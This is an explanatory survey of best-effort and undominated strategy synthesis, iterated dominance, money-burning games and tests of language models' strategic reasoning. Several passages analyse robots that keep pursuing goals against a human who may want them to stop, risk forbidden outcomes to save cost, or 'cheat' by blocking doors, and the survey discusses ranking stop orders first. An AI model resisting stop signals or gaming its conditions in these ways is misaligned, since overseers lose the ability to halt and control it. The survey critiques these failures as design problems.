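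A remaining weakness is that best effort treats the goal as a whole. If a robot has to deliver a package and return a tray, and the package falls down a shaft, the history's value is −1, so any behavior is then best-effort, including leaving the tray behind. *Optimal LTLf Synthesis* (2026) addresses goals with several objectives that the agent can't guarantee together. Its methods optimize over these objectives, and some also exploit the environment's behavior so far. A prototype scaled well and added only minor overhead.

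### Planning for several possible environments

A designer may want a robot to succeed in normal conditions and still do its best when something goes wrong. *Synthesizing strategies under expected and exceptional environment behaviors* (2020) shows that if a strategy can guarantee the goal in the expected environment, some strategy does so while also making a best effort in a wider set of exceptional environments.

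With arbitrary assumptions, however, there may be no single strategy that is best-effort for all of them. Aminof, De Giacomo and colleagues (2021), in *Synthesizing Best-effort Strategies under Multiple Environment Specifications*, give the example of an agent that picks heads or tails and wants the environment to make the same choice afterward. If the environment will pick heads under one assumption and tails under another, the agent needs to make a different choice for each.

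A strategy that is best-effort for every assumption provably exists when the assumptions form a chain, with each allowing everything the previous one does and possibly more. One can find all such strategies by taking the best-effort strategies for the narrowest assumption, keeping those that are also best-effort for the next, and continuing along the chain. Finding one is still 2EXPTIME-complete.

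Their example is a driver halfway along an uphill road who wants to reach the far end and has left the snow tires at home. Under the narrowest assumption, the car never slips. Under the second, the car may slip without snow tires, and a driver who slips going forward and immediately tries again is stuck forever. The widest assumption drops the rule about getting stuck, so trying again might work.

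| Plan | Never slips | May slip, retrying gets stuck | May slip, retrying may work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep going forward | winning | not best-effort | best-effort |
| Go home for snow tires first | winning | best-effort | best-effort |
| Go forward, but fetch the tires after a slip | winning | best-effort | best-effort |

Only the middle assumption rules out stubbornly going forward. A designer who considered only the most optimistic and most permissive descriptions of the road would have allowed that strategy. The table also shows that best effort does not distinguish between driving straight to the destination and making an unnecessary trip home, since both reach the goal.

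Aminof, De Giacomo and colleagues developed a more practical algorithm for chains of assumptions in *Effective Approach to LTLf Best-Effort Synthesis in Multi-Tier Environments* (2024). In their example, a robot delivers packages in a building where a child has keys to some of the doors, but the designer doesn't know which. Each assumption in the chain gives the child more keys than the one before. At every step, the robot guarantees delivery under each assumption where it can. Under the others, it keeps delivery possible if the child might cooperate.

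A direct extension of the 2021 algorithm would combine the boards for all the assumptions into a single board, whose size would grow exponentially with the number of assumptions. The newer algorithm solves the games for each assumption separately and combines the solutions while the robot is running, so the computation needed grows only linearly.

### When the probabilities are unknown

Some environments behave randomly rather than choosing their moves. A designer may know which outcomes are possible but not the probability ranges used in the robust decision processes discussed earlier. Aminof, De Giacomo and colleagues (2023), in *Stochastic Best-Effort Strategies for Borel Goals*, extend best effort to this case. They prove that an undominated strategy exists for a very broad class of goals, including every goal expressible in LTL. The history test still has three values, which now depend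 on whether the probability of success is 0, 1 or in between. For LTL goals, finding an undominated strategy is no harder than finding an optimal strategy when the probabilities are known.

The robot at the door shows why probability matters. If the person lets the door open with a fixed probability of only 1 percent at each step, the robot has about a 63 percent chance of getting in within 100 attempts and a 99.3 percent chance within 500. If it never stops trying, it gets in with probability 1, although no finite number of attempts guarantees success.

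But the 2023 paper also allows probabilities that depend on the past. If the chance that the door opens on the nth attempt is 1/(n + 1)², each attempt could succeed, yet the robot has only a 50 percent chance of ever getting in.

*Beyond Strong-Cyclic* (2022) shows how to find best-effort policies using ordinary decision processes. For LTL and LTLf goals, a finite-memory policy that is best-effort under one set of probabilities is also best-effort under any other set that makes the same outcomes possible. A designer can therefore assign convenient positive probabilities to the possible outcomes and solve the resulting decision process without estimating the true probabilities.

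The drawback of this robustness is that it ignores how likely each outcome is. Suppose the robot gets one attempt at whichever corridor it chooses, and the east door opens with a probability of 99 percent and the west door with 1 percent. Both corridors are still best-effort, and would be if the numbers were swapped, because only the set of possible outcomes matters. To prefer the east corridor, the robot needs information about the probabilities.

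## When actions have costs, undominated strategies can gamble

If an agent can only meet or miss its goal, an undominated strategy never gives up a guaranteed success. This changes when the agent also cares about the cost of reaching the goal. *Beyond Winning Strategies* (Muvvala, Ho and Lahijanian, 2024) studies games in which a robot must reach a goal position using as little energy as possible. Each robot action has a positive whole-number cost, the environment's moves have no cost, and a run that never reaches the goal has infinite cost.

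### A cheap route that may never arrive

In their example, the robot first chooses between two directions. One leads to a fork with two routes to the goal. The fixed route has a total cost of 10, and the flexible route costs between 3 and 10, depending on the environment. The other direction leads to something like the door in the previous section. Depending on the environment, the robot may get through to the goal at once, for a total cost of 1, or have to keep trying, possibly forever. Once at the door, the robot can't return to the fork.

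| Strategy | Lowest cost | Highest cost | Undominated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed route | 10 | 10 | no |
| Flexible route | 3 | 10 | yes |
| Door | 1 | infinite | yes |

The flexible route dominates the fixed one, since it never costs more and may cost less. It doesn't dominate the door strategy, which has the lowest cost of all in an environment where the door opens at once. If only success counted, both routes would dominate the door strategy, since they always reach the goal and it may not.

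The door is undominated for the same reason as Delete in the disk-space table, even though the robot may save as little as 2 units and may fail the whole task.

### The test for undominated strategies

The three-valued history test for win-or-lose goals doesn't distinguish low-cost successes from high-cost ones, so Muvvala and colleagues use costs instead. Let h be a history and σ a strategy.

- The worst-case cost W(h, σ) is the highest total cost the environment can cause from h onward, including what the robot has already spent.
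- The cooperative cost C(h, σ) is the lowest total cost possible if the environment helps.
- W(h) is the lowest worst-case cost that any strategy can secure from h. It is infinite if no strategy can guarantee the goal.
- C*(h) is the lowest cooperative cost among the strategies that secure W(h).

A strategy σ is undominated exactly when, at every history h where it has to choose an action, either

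C(h, σ) < W(h)

or

C(h, σ) = W(h, σ) = W(h) = C*(h).

In words, either the strategy might still cost less than the best available guarantee, or it always costs exactly that much and no strategy with the same guarantee could cost less.

As in the proof for win-or-lose goals, the environment can respond in the worst way to a rival that first departs from σ after h, and in the best way to σ. So the rival can dominate σ only if its worst cost is no higher than σ's best cost. If σ's best cost is lower than any cost a rival can guarantee, no such rival can dominate σ.

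In the example, W is 10 at the start. The door passes because 1 is less than 10, and the flexible route passes because 3 is less than 10. The fixed route fails the first condition because it always costs 10. It fails the second because the flexible route offers the same guarantee and might cost only 3.

### Why the past matters

A best-effort strategy for a win-or-lose goal requires only the current position on the game board, but when there are costs or payoffs, it may also require the history of play that led there. *Admissibility in Quantitative Graph Games*, which has a similar test for games that go on forever, gives an example in which higher payoffs are better.

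A player can take a payoff of at least 5 or move on to a position where it can secure only 3. If it moves on, it may later face a choice between a safe option that never pays more than 5 and a gamble that pays between 2 and 9. If the game had begun after the first choice, the safe option would be undominated. But a player that gave up the guaranteed 5 has to gamble, because the safe option can never pay more than that.

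As with Elga's two bets, the rule doesn't let the agent cut its losses halfway through.

Muvvala and colleagues give a version with costs, in which two paths lead to the same junction. On one path, the robot passes up a guaranteed total cost of 6, so at the junction it may take only the branch that could still keep the total below 6. If it arrives by the other path, it may take either branch.

### Keeping a guarantee where one exists

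To prevent such gambles, Muvvala and colleagues define an admissible winning strategy. It is undominated, and it guarantees the goal whenever some strategy can. In the first example, this rules out the door and leaves the flexible route.

The definition protects success but doesn't require the lowest worst-case cost. A route that always arrives but costs anywhere from 2 to 50 would also qualify if the robot had a budget of at least 50, even if another route never costs more than 10. A designer who wants the lowest worst-case cost can first select the strategies that achieve it, then choose one with the lowest cooperative cost, much like the tie-breaks for worst-case rules. Such a strategy always exists, and at least one needs no memory.

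To compute all the undominated strategies, the designer sets an energy budget. The algorithm then has three steps.

1. It expands the game into a tree of all possible runs, ending each branch when the robot reaches the goal or exceeds the budget. Exceeding the budget counts as an infinite cost.
2. It works backward through the tree twice, once assuming that the environment always raises the cost and once assuming that it always lowers it. This gives the worst-case and cooperative costs of every position.
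3. It searches forward from the start and remembers the lowest guarantee on the current branch. It keeps an action if the cooperative cost after it is below that guarantee, or if the costs satisfy the equality condition.

For admissible winning strategies, the third step also discards any action that gives up a guarantee. With a fixed budget, the running time is polynomial in the size of the game, but the tree can grow very quickly as the budget increases. If the robot and the environment each have four moves, each extra round can multiply the number of runs by 16.

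The third step is stricter than the theorem it is supposed to implement. Suppose a robot gives up a guaranteed cost of 5 to try a door that might let it through for 1. The door stays shut, and the only remaining route brings the total cost to 8 or 9. The plan is undominated because it might have cost 1. But the search compares 8 with the earlier guarantee of 5 and rejects the only remaining action, which leaves the robot with no permitted action. A correct search would have to take into account that the gamble could have succeeded on another branch.

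### A grid, an arch and a forbidden place

In one of the paper's illustrations, a robot on a grid has to reach a goal square while avoiding a second agent. They take turns moving one square at a time, neither may enter the lava, and each of the robot's steps uses 1 unit of energy. With a budget of 12 units, the robot can guarantee success by going the long way around. With only 5, it can't guarantee success, so it has to gamble on a short path that works only if the other agent cooperates.

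An undominated strategy may not guarantee success, even when the robot has a strategy that does. In a second layout, the robot may go north, which keeps the guarantee, or west, which gives it up. Under an admissible winning strategy, the robot goes north and takes a shorter path if the other agent stays in its corner. Best-effort synthesis without costs would also keep the guarantee but wouldn't prefer the shorter path.

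In another example, a robot arm has to build an arch from two boxes with a third block on top, either a box or a cylinder. Each action costs 1, except moving the cylinder, which costs 2. As in the earlier arch example, a human can undo the robot's work, so the robot can't guarantee success. A robot following an undominated strategy keeps trying, with either block. If the strategy also has the lowest cooperative cost among worst-case optimal strategies, the robot uses the box, because moving it costs less.

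Another example, in the paper's appendix, is more worrying. The robot can finish by putting a box in a place that only it can reach, or by arranging two boxes in an area it shares with a human. The first box must never end up in one particular spot in the shared area. Using the shared area has a lower cost, but the human could move the box to the forbidden spot. An admissible winning strategy uses the private place, while an ordinary undominated strategy may use the shared area and depend on the human's cooperation.

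The designer's ban gives no special protection because it is part of the goal. Breaking it has the same infinite cost as running out of energy, and the rule lets the robot risk either one to save a few units. In the grid model, a collision likewise counts the same as a late arrival.

These examples illustrate which moves each rule allows. Muvvala and colleagues did not measure how often robots following the rules had accidents.

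### The cost of never giving up

De Giacomo and colleagues argue that when a human companion may interfere with a robot, the robot should keep pursuing its goal by exploiting the human's reactions rather than give up. This makes sense if the human is only in the way. But a human who keeps taking apart the arch the robot is building may want it to stop, and these planning models treat removing a block as just another move by the environment.

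Adding energy costs doesn't solve this problem, because failure already has infinite cost. A robot that quits before reaching the goal is certain to incur that infinite cost, while one that keeps trying incurs a finite cost if it ever succeeds. Quitting is therefore dominated while success remains possible, no matter how much energy the robot has used. If the robot has an energy budget, it eventually has too little energy left to finish. From then on every action is undominated, so the rule permits stopping but doesn't require it.

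A designer can make stopping acceptable by assigning it a cost. Suppose each attempt to open the door costs 1, and stopping to report failure adds 5. Stopping at once costs 5, and no strategy dominates it, because trying the door first costs at least 6 if the door stays shut. Trying forever is also undominated, because at every point the next attempt might open the door at a cost of 1, which is less than the cost of stopping.

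But if the designer counts a report of failure as an acceptable ending, the robot can always guarantee an acceptable ending. An admissible winning strategy then has to end the task within the budget. With a budget of 12, the robot can make at most seven attempts before it stops. The designer still has to decide in advance that stopping is acceptable. The costs also measure only how much of the budget repeated attempts use, not how dangerous they are.

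### Separating safety from the rest of the task

When stopping or avoiding harm matters more than finishing the task, the designer can specify it separately. The main methods for doing this differ in what they guarantee and in how the robot behaves beyond that guarantee.

| Method | What it guarantees | Beyond the guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Hard constraint | the constraint, whatever the environment does | if no strategy can guarantee it, the method returns none |
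| Ranked goals | the highest rank the robot can currently guarantee | the robot tries for higher ranks without risking this one |
| Best fixed set of goals | particular goals, chosen in advance | the robot may miss the other goals |
| Highest total value | a total value, but not which goals provide it | one goal can give way to others |

A hard constraint would solve the problem with the forbidden spot. The robot couldn't put the box anywhere in the shared area, because the human might move it, so it would have to use the private place. If that place were unavailable, the robot would have to leave the task unfinished.

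Ranked goals allow more flexibility. In *LTLf Adaptive Synthesis for Multi-Tier Goals in Nondeterministic Domains*, De Giacomo, Parretti and Zhu (2025) consider a list of goals in which each includes everything the previous one requires. Their example is a cleaning robot in a circular building, where a manager can close the gates around the laboratories. The robot should clean Office D. It would be better to clean Lab II as well, and better still to clean Lab II before Office D.

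The robot can reach Office D without passing a gate, so it can guarantee the first rank. Going to the lab first might leave it locked in, so it gives up the third rank, cleans the office, and then cleans the lab if the gates are open. A best-effort strategy for the first rank alone could stop after the office, while one for the second rank alone could go to the lab first and get trapped. The computation is quadratic in the number of ranks because it covers every pair.

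However, the method protects the first rank only while the robot can guarantee it. If the manager could also lock Office D, the robot might be unable to guarantee any of the three ranks. It would then aim for the highest rank still possible and might go to the lab first, at the risk of never reaching the office. A designer who puts a safety requirement first should therefore check that the robot can always guarantee it. Once no rank is possible, the strategy ends, whereas ordinary best effort would allow any action.

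Obeying a stop order is a good candidate for the first rank, because a robot can usually guarantee that it will halt. If finishing the arch ranked second, the robot would work until someone told it to stop. But the designer has to include obedience to stop orders in the ranking from the start. *Incremental LTLf Synthesis* (2026) deals with goals that arrive during a run and notes that a new goal may conflict with the existing ones, so that no strategy can guarantee them all. If a stop order arrives as a new goal in this way, someone still has to decide whether it takes priority over finishing the arch.

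### Meeting as many goals as possible

If goals have no natural order, the designer can ask the agent to achieve as many as possible. *Optimal LTLf Synthesis* compares three ways to do this, using the example of a robot that should visit five rooms. One path leads to Room 1. On the other, the environment decides whether the robot can visit Rooms 2 and 3 or Rooms 4 and 5.

| What the robot maximizes | What it does | Rooms ensured |
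|---|---|---|
| Goals it can name in advance | goes to Room 1 | 1 |
| Goals it is sure to meet in total | takes the other path | 2 |
| The same total, updated after every step | also goes from Room 2 to Rooms 4 and 5 if that becomes possible | 2 at first, sometimes 3 later |

The designer can give the goals different weights, but then several minor goals may together outweigh a safety goal. To prevent this, the designer can turn the safety goal back into a hard constraint by maximizing the total only among strategies that guarantee it in every run.

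Choosing weights is easier when the designer knows which goals can be met together. *Multi-Property Synthesis* (Weinhuber, Schnitzer and colleagues, 2026) gives a method for finding all the largest sets of goals that a robot can guarantee together. For instance, a robot might be able to guarantee goals 1 and 2, or goals 2 and 3, but not all three. Once the robot has met the chosen goals, it takes a "done" action and stops. In a navigation test with 17 goals, the tool took 1,003 seconds, compared with 2,813 seconds for checking sets of goals separately. The method doesn't yet adapt if more goals become possible during a run.

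A robot can also use experience to decide which goals are worth pursuing. *Adaptive Strategies for GR(1) Games* (Krishna, Mallik and Suman, 2026) considers a vacuum robot that should keep visiting every room, provided that every door keeps opening. An ordinary strategy may abandon all the rooms if a single door stays shut, or "cheat" by blocking a door itself so that the condition fails. The paper's method prepares a strategy for each possible set of working doors, and none of these strategies blocks a door. While the robot runs, it estimates which doors still open and increasingly uses the matching strategy.

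Unlike best effort, this gives the robot a reason to stop waiting at a door that never opens. With probability 1, the robot eventually settles on a strategy that visits as many rooms as possible, and in the researchers' tests it did so within a few hundred steps. The proof assumes that the time between openings is bounded for every door that keeps opening, and that the robot can't affect which doors keep opening except by blocking them. A human who takes the arch apart because the robot keeps rebuilding it would violate the second assumption.

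## Removing dominated strategies round by round

Sometimes the state an agent is unsure about is another agent's choice. If the other agent also avoids dominated strategies, the first agent can rule out some of its choices, and more of the first agent's own acts may then be dominated.

In the disk-space problem, suppose a second agent manages backups. A folder that the user needs is backed up (state B) if the backup agent copied it, and is the only copy (state C) if it didn't. If the backup agent always does better by copying than by skipping, the first agent can rule out state C. Without that state, Delete dominates Ask. Both acts survived the first round of removal, but only Delete survives the second, so the possible loss of 100 no longer affects the choice.

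Iterated admissibility is the general form of this procedure. It removes every weakly dominated strategy of every player, looks for dominated strategies in the smaller game that remains, and repeats until there is nothing left to remove. In the first round, an agent needs to know only its own payoffs. In the second, it also has to know the other agents' payoffs and trust them to avoid dominated strategies. In the third, it has to trust them to trust it. (It takes some care to say what players could believe that would make all the rounds reasonable together.)

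### When the order of removal matters

In a finite game, the order in which players remove strictly dominated strategies doesn't affect the final result. Suppose strategy a is strictly worse than b against everything the other players can do. If the players remove some other strategy first, a is still strictly worse than b against whatever is left. If they remove b first, some strategy c must be strictly better than b, and therefore strictly better than a. So a strategy that can be removed now can still be removed later, and any two first removals can lead to the same reduced game. Apt (2018), in *Uniform Proofs of Order Independence for Various Strategy Elimination Procedures*, bases the proof on Newman's lemma, a general result about step-by-step reductions. If no sequence of steps goes on forever, and any two first steps can lead to a common result, then every sequence ends with the same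 result.

In infinite games, the strategies that survive can depend on which ones are removed first. Suppose naming the whole number n gives a payoff of n, so every choice is strictly dominated by a larger one. Someone could remove every number except 7 in one step, and 7 would survive because no larger number is left to dominate it, while someone else could keep 8 in the same way.

Weak dominance can depend on the order even in a tiny game. In this one, the row player's payoff comes first.

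| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| T | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| M | 1, 1 | 2, 1 |
| B | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

M weakly dominates T because the two tie against L and M does better against R. M also weakly dominates B because the two tie against R and M does better against L. The column player has no dominated strategy at first, but removing either T or B creates one.

| Removed first | Removed next | What is left | Payoffs |
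|---|---|---|---|
| T | L, which pays the column player 0 against B, where R pays 1 | M and B against R | 2, 1 |
| B | R, which pays the column player 0 against T, where L pays 1 | T and M against L | 1, 1 |
| T and B together | nothing | M against L or R | 1, 1 or 2, 1 |

M does better than B only when the column player chooses L. Once L is removed, M and B give equal payoffs, so B survives even though M dominated it at the start.

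This can leave both players with a payoff of 0, even when each has applied the rule until nothing was left to remove. Suppose the row player removes B and then R. T and M now look equally good to it, and it picks T. The column player meanwhile removes T and then L, so it picks R, and both get 0. If the row player had removed T and B together, it would have played M and been sure of at least 1.

The usual remedy is to remove all weakly dominated strategies of all players in each round, which gives everyone the same answer. *A Primer on Strategic Games* (2011) points out that in some games this procedure stops before reaching a single solution, even though removing fewer strategies per round would reach one.

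Marx and Swinkels (1997), in *Order independence for iterated weak dominance*, identified a class of games in which the order of removal doesn't matter. Their condition, called "transference of decisionmaker indifference", requires that whenever a player gets the same payoff from two of its strategies, given what the others do, all the other players are also indifferent between the two. Every order then ends in the same game, apart from strategy names and duplicates that give every player the same payoffs.

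The example violates this condition in row M, where the column player gets 1 from both L and R, but the row player gets 1 from one and 2 from the other. If we raise the column player's payoff from 1 to 1.1 in the two cells that pay 2, 1, that tie disappears, the condition holds, and every order of removal leads to payoffs of 2 and 1.1.

Many games satisfy the condition. In a two-player game where one side's gain is always the other's loss, a tie for one player is also a tie for the other. *Order Independence for Iterated Weak Dominance*, an earlier version of the paper, notes that the condition also holds for games played in turns if their payoffs are generic, which roughly means that no player values two different endings equally. Two strategies can then tie for one player only if they lead to the same ending, so they tie for every player.

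For other games, Marx and Swinkels define a more careful rule called nice weak dominance. It removes a weakly dominated strategy only if every tie between that strategy and the one that dominates it is also a tie for all the other players. The order of removal never matters under this rule, and no order of ordinary weak removal leaves more strategies than this rule does, again ignoring duplicates. In the example, the rule removes T and B and then stops, because the column player's tie between L and R is not a tie for the row player.

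### An option to burn money

Even when the order is not a problem, repeated removal can lead to strange conclusions. Eric van Damme published the best-known case in 1989, and Ben-Porath and Dekel independently found it in *Signaling Future Actions and the Potential for Sacrifice* (1992).

Two agents each choose X or Y without communicating. If both choose X, the first gets 4 and the second gets 1. If both choose Y, the first gets 1 and the second gets 4. If they choose differently, both get 0. No strategy is dominated, and the game favors neither agent.

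Now suppose the first agent can publicly burn 2 of its own points before the two agents choose. A strategy for the first agent consists of keeping or burning the points and then making a choice. A strategy for the second agent consists of a response to each case, so "X, Y" means choosing X if the first agent keeps its points and Y if it burns them.

| First agent | X, X | X, Y | Y, X | Y, Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
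| Keep, then X | 4, 1 | 4, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Keep, then Y | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 4 | 1, 4 |
| Burn, then X | 2, 1 | −2, 0 | 2, 1 | −2, 0 |
| Burn, then Y | −2, 0 | −1, 4 | −2, 0 | −1, 4 |

The removals go as follows.

1. "Burn, then Y" pays at most −1, and "Keep, then Y" never pays less than 0, so the first agent drops "Burn, then Y".
2. If the first agent burns its points, it will now choose X. The second agent should respond to burning with X, so it drops "X, Y" and "Y, Y".
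3. "Burn, then X" now pays 2 for certain. "Keep, then Y" pays at most 1, so the first agent drops it.
4. If the first agent keeps its points, it will now also choose X. The second agent drops "Y, X" and always chooses X.
5. "Keep, then X" now pays 4 and "Burn, then X" pays 2, so the first agent drops burning altogether.

The first agent gets its favorite outcome without burning anything, merely because it had the option to burn. This result does not depend on the order of removal, because only one agent has anything to remove in each round.

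With these payoffs, the amount the agent could burn can be anything above 1 and below 3. If lotteries can dominate, an amount slightly above 0.2 is enough, because an agent that keeps its points and chooses X a fifth of the time averages 0.8 points whatever the other agent does.

Letting the first agent burn only one fixed amount isn't always enough. In another of Ben-Porath and Dekel's examples, both agents get 90 from one way of coordinating, 72 from the other and 0 from a mismatch. The first agent can guarantee itself an average of 40 by randomizing, so it must burn at least 32 to show clearly that it is aiming for the better outcome. That leaves it with at most 58, which is too little to rule out keeping its points and settling for 72.

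Letting the agent burn either of two amounts, such as 33 or 16, solves the problem. Burning 33 and then settling for 72 would leave 39, less than the 40 the agent can guarantee, so an agent that burns 33 must be aiming for 90. It can therefore secure 57 by burning 33. Burning 16 and settling for 72 would leave 56, less than that 57, so an agent that burns 16 must also be aiming for 90, and it can secure 74 this way. An agent that burns nothing has passed up 74, so it can't be planning to settle for 72.

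Ben-Porath and Dekel prove that this always works in finite games if the agent can burn multiples of a small enough unit, the agent prefers one outcome to all others, and the opponent's only best response at that outcome is to play its part in it.

### Whether to accept the conclusion

The best reason to accept it is that each step looks like an ordinary inference from what someone has given up. Ben-Porath and Dekel describe an earlier game in which a player can either take a sure payoff of 2 or play a coordination game that pays it 5 or 1. A player who chooses the coordination game is surely not planning to get 1. The reasoning about burning has the same form, since an agent that doesn't burn has passed up a sure 2 and so must be hoping for 4.

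But the payoff of 2 in the burning game is guaranteed only if the second agent would have understood burning as a sign of X, while the payoff in the other game doesn't depend on what anyone infers. Step 5 makes this problem worse by concluding that the first agent will never burn its points, even though step 2 removed two of the second agent's strategies because the first agent might. The second agent then has no reason to care how it would have responded to burning, although the whole argument depends on that response.

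The result also depends on who can burn. If the agents can burn one after the other, the last one with the option gets its favorite outcome. If they can burn at the same time, the procedure may achieve little. In an example where both agents do best by cooperating, it removes only one of each agent's eight strategies and leaves in place an outcome in which both burn points and then fail to cooperate. Nearly any agent can waste time or money, so the person who writes down the game largely decides who wins by choosing which agents can burn. Ben-Porath and Dekel themselves conclude that signaling future actions in this way is problematic. They also cite the economist Ariel Rubinstein's observation that people don't regard burning money as relevant to the game. Laboratory experiments have found little support for the predicted effect.

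If the first agent burns no points, the second agent gets 1 from X if the first agent chooses X and 4 from Y if the first agent chooses Y. X is the better choice for the second agent only if it is more than 80 percent sure that the first will choose X. Most agents that don't burn points have probably never considered doing so, so their inaction isn't evidence of what they will choose. The second agent therefore has good reason to reject the conclusion that it should choose X, unless it knows that the first has gone through all five steps.

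### How hard it is to compute

Conitzer and Sandholm show that strict and weak removal also differ in the computation they require. Strict removal gives the same result in any order, so a program can remove strategies as it finds them and finish in polynomial time. Removing weakly dominated strategies until none remain is also fast, but deciding whether some order of removal would eliminate a particular strategy is NP-complete, even with two players and payoffs of only 0 and 1. So is deciding whether some order would leave each player with a single strategy.

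The proof turns a logic puzzle, in which the solver must make each variable true or false, into a game. For each variable, one player has a "true" strategy and a "false" strategy. The "true" strategy can be removed only if one particular column is removed before another, and the "false" strategy only if that column is removed after the other, so no order removes both. Choosing an order therefore also chooses a value for every variable, and the target strategy can be removed only if those values solve the puzzle.

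If agents might remove strategies in any order, a designer who wants to be sure that none of them will rule out an option, such as asking the user, has to check whether any order of removal eliminates it. Fixing the order in advance avoids this problem, and Marx and Swinkels's condition at least partly avoids it. *On the Complexity of Iterated Weak Dominance in Constant-Sum Games* (2011) shows that, for two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss, an algorithm can decide in polynomial time whether a given action can be eliminated. Deciding whether removal can end in a particular smaller game is still NP-complete for these games.

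Even when only strictly dominated strategies are removed, the order of removal can change the result if an agent considers only simple lotteries. Conitzer and Sandholm show that this happens when a dominating lottery may use at most two strategies, because removing one strategy can eliminate the only allowed lottery that dominates another. With a limit of three, deciding whether a strategy can be removed is NP-complete. In games where players have private information, the number of rounds can grow exponentially.

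### Agents that learn by trial and error

A learning agent may not know the game. It tries actions, observes their payoffs and gradually favors the better ones. A standard requirement is "no regret", meaning that any shortfall between its average payoff and that of the best single action in hindsight shrinks toward zero over time. Such agents eventually drop dominated actions, but Wu, Xu and Yao (2021) prove in *Multi-Agent Learning for Iterative Dominance Elimination* that getting through all the rounds can take exponentially long.

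They use a game called "Diamond in the Rough". With three actions for each agent and a penalty of 100, it looks like this.

| | B plays 1 | B plays 2 | B plays 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A plays 1 | 1, 1 | 1, −100 | 1, −100 |
| A plays 2 | 2, 1 | 2, 2 | 2, −100 |
| A plays 3 | −100, 1 | 3, 2 | 3, 3 |

At first, only A's action 1 is dominated. Once A drops it, B's action 2 is better than B's action 1 in every remaining case. Once B drops action 1, A's action 3 is better than A's action 2 in the same way, and so on. Every removed action is strictly dominated, so the order of removal doesn't affect the result. The process ends at the outcome that is best for both players. If each player has K actions, it takes 2K − 2 rounds.

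Wu and colleagues consider a broad family of algorithms that keep a running score for each action and add the latest payoffs to it. If the penalty is large enough, then at any given round up to 3^(K−2), where K is the number of actions, there is at least a one in four chance that one of the agents gives its best action zero probability. With 20 actions, this limit is about 387 million rounds. The result holds even if the agents see exactly what each of their actions would have earned on average.

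This happens because the agents never discount old payoffs. Each action looks good until the other agent drops the action that made it good, and by then the first action has built up a high score. The longer the agents have played, the longer that score takes to fall, so each removal multiplies the total time by a constant.

A stronger requirement, called no swap regret, doesn't solve the problem. Under the best guarantee Wu and colleagues cite, agents in a game with ten actions each and a penalty of 10 could still go ten trillion rounds without playing the best pair of actions, and earn at most half its payoff. In simulations, such agents were still stuck on their first few actions after 100 million rounds.

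The paper's solution is an algorithm called Exp3-DH, which shrinks all the old scores a little in every round, so that by round t a payoff from round τ has a weight of (τ/t)^β. With β = 10, a payoff from halfway through the run counts about a thousandth as much as a new one. If all the agents use this algorithm, they complete the rounds of removing strictly dominated strategies in polynomial time.

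Removing dominated strategies until none are left isn't always good for the players. Wu and colleagues also discuss the economist George Akerlof's market for used cars, in which only the sellers can tell good cars from bad. A good car is worth $1,000 to a buyer and $800 to its owner, a medium car $500 and $400, and a bad car nothing to either. If the three kinds are equally common, buyers rule out any price above $500, the average value of a car to them. The owners of good cars then leave the market, which lowers the average to $250. The owners of medium cars leave too, and only worthless cars remain.

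Removing dominated strategies may still benefit people outside the game, such as buyers. *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude* (2026) removes competing sellers' strictly dominated strategies round by round and uses the result to derive a limit on the prices that learning agents can sustain in the long run.

### Whether language models avoid dominated choices

In *The internal anatomy of strategic choice in large language models*, Ferraz, Houf and Ferrea (2026) tested four open-weight models on all 144 two-player games in which each player has two actions and ranks the four outcomes from 1 to 4 without ties. The models were Qwen2.5-72B in both base and instruction-tuned versions, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, and GPT-OSS-120B. Each model played every game once in each of four wordings, which varied the labels and order of the actions. Before the tests, the researchers used dominance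 and equilibrium reasoning to identify the recommended action in each game.

The models chose the recommended action between 71 and 89 percent of the time. They did best when both players had a dominant action, and did worse as the games required more reasoning. GPT-OSS, the only one that reasons at length before answering, stayed near the top throughout. People who played the same games showed a similar decline.

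A model can succeed in the easiest games without checking for dominance, because a dominant action is also the best response to an opponent who tosses a coin. The three other models mostly behaved as if they faced such an opponent. Checking for dominance can lead to a different choice when only the opponent has a dominant action. Suppose Up yields 2 against Left and 4 against Right, while Down yields 3 and 1. Against a coin toss, Up is better, averaging 3 to Down's 2. But if Left is dominant for the opponent, a player who removes Right should choose Down.

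On a scale where 1 means responding to an opponent who chooses by coin toss and 2 means responding to an opponent who plays at level 1, the three models and the human players scored near 1, and GPT-OSS scored 2.07. The researchers also used linear probes to look for the opponent's incentives in the models' internal activity. They could detect the model's own incentives this way, but did no better than chance on the opponent's. A linear probe can miss information stored in a more complicated form, but the result fits the models' behavior.

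Newer models can follow longer chains of reasoning. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (Zhang and Sarkar, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, Qwen 3.6 27B, Gemma 4 31B and DeepSeek v4 Pro on chains of up to ten steps. In one of its four games, each player asks for 50 to 70 points and receives them, plus a bonus of 24 points for asking for exactly 2 fewer than the other player. A player who doesn't think about the opponent asks for 70. The best response to that is 68, the best response to 68 is 66, and so on down to 50.

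In one condition, the researchers told the model how many steps its opponent took. In the other, the model had to infer this number from 30 of the opponent's past moves. The table gives the percentage of exactly correct choices in the first condition, then in the second, with the least noisy of the three kinds of history they tried.

| Model | Requests from 50 to 70 | All-pay auction | Dividing a sum | Five-player ring |
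|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 49 / 81 | 54 / 14 | 49 / 2 | 41 / 61 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 91 / 91 | 93 / 10 | 84 / 1 | 86 / 64 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 89 / 90 | 88 / 14 | 88 / 3 | 71 / 66 |
| DeepSeek v4 Pro | 90 / 81 | 91 / 18 | 87 / 1 | 87 / 55 |

When told the opponent's level, three of the models were usually right. Sonnet's individual steps were correct, but beyond the fourth level it tended to stop one step early. It was within one step of the right answer at least 91 percent of the time in every game. Inferring the level from past play was much harder in two of the games, and an agent dealing with strangers usually has to do this.

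These steps are best responses, though, not removals of dominated strategies, so a model could score perfectly without removing any. Every correct answer in the 50-to-70 game survives any number of rounds of removing strictly dominated strategies, because each is the best response to another. The best response to 70 is 68, the best response to 68 is 66, and so on down to 50, to which the best response is 70.

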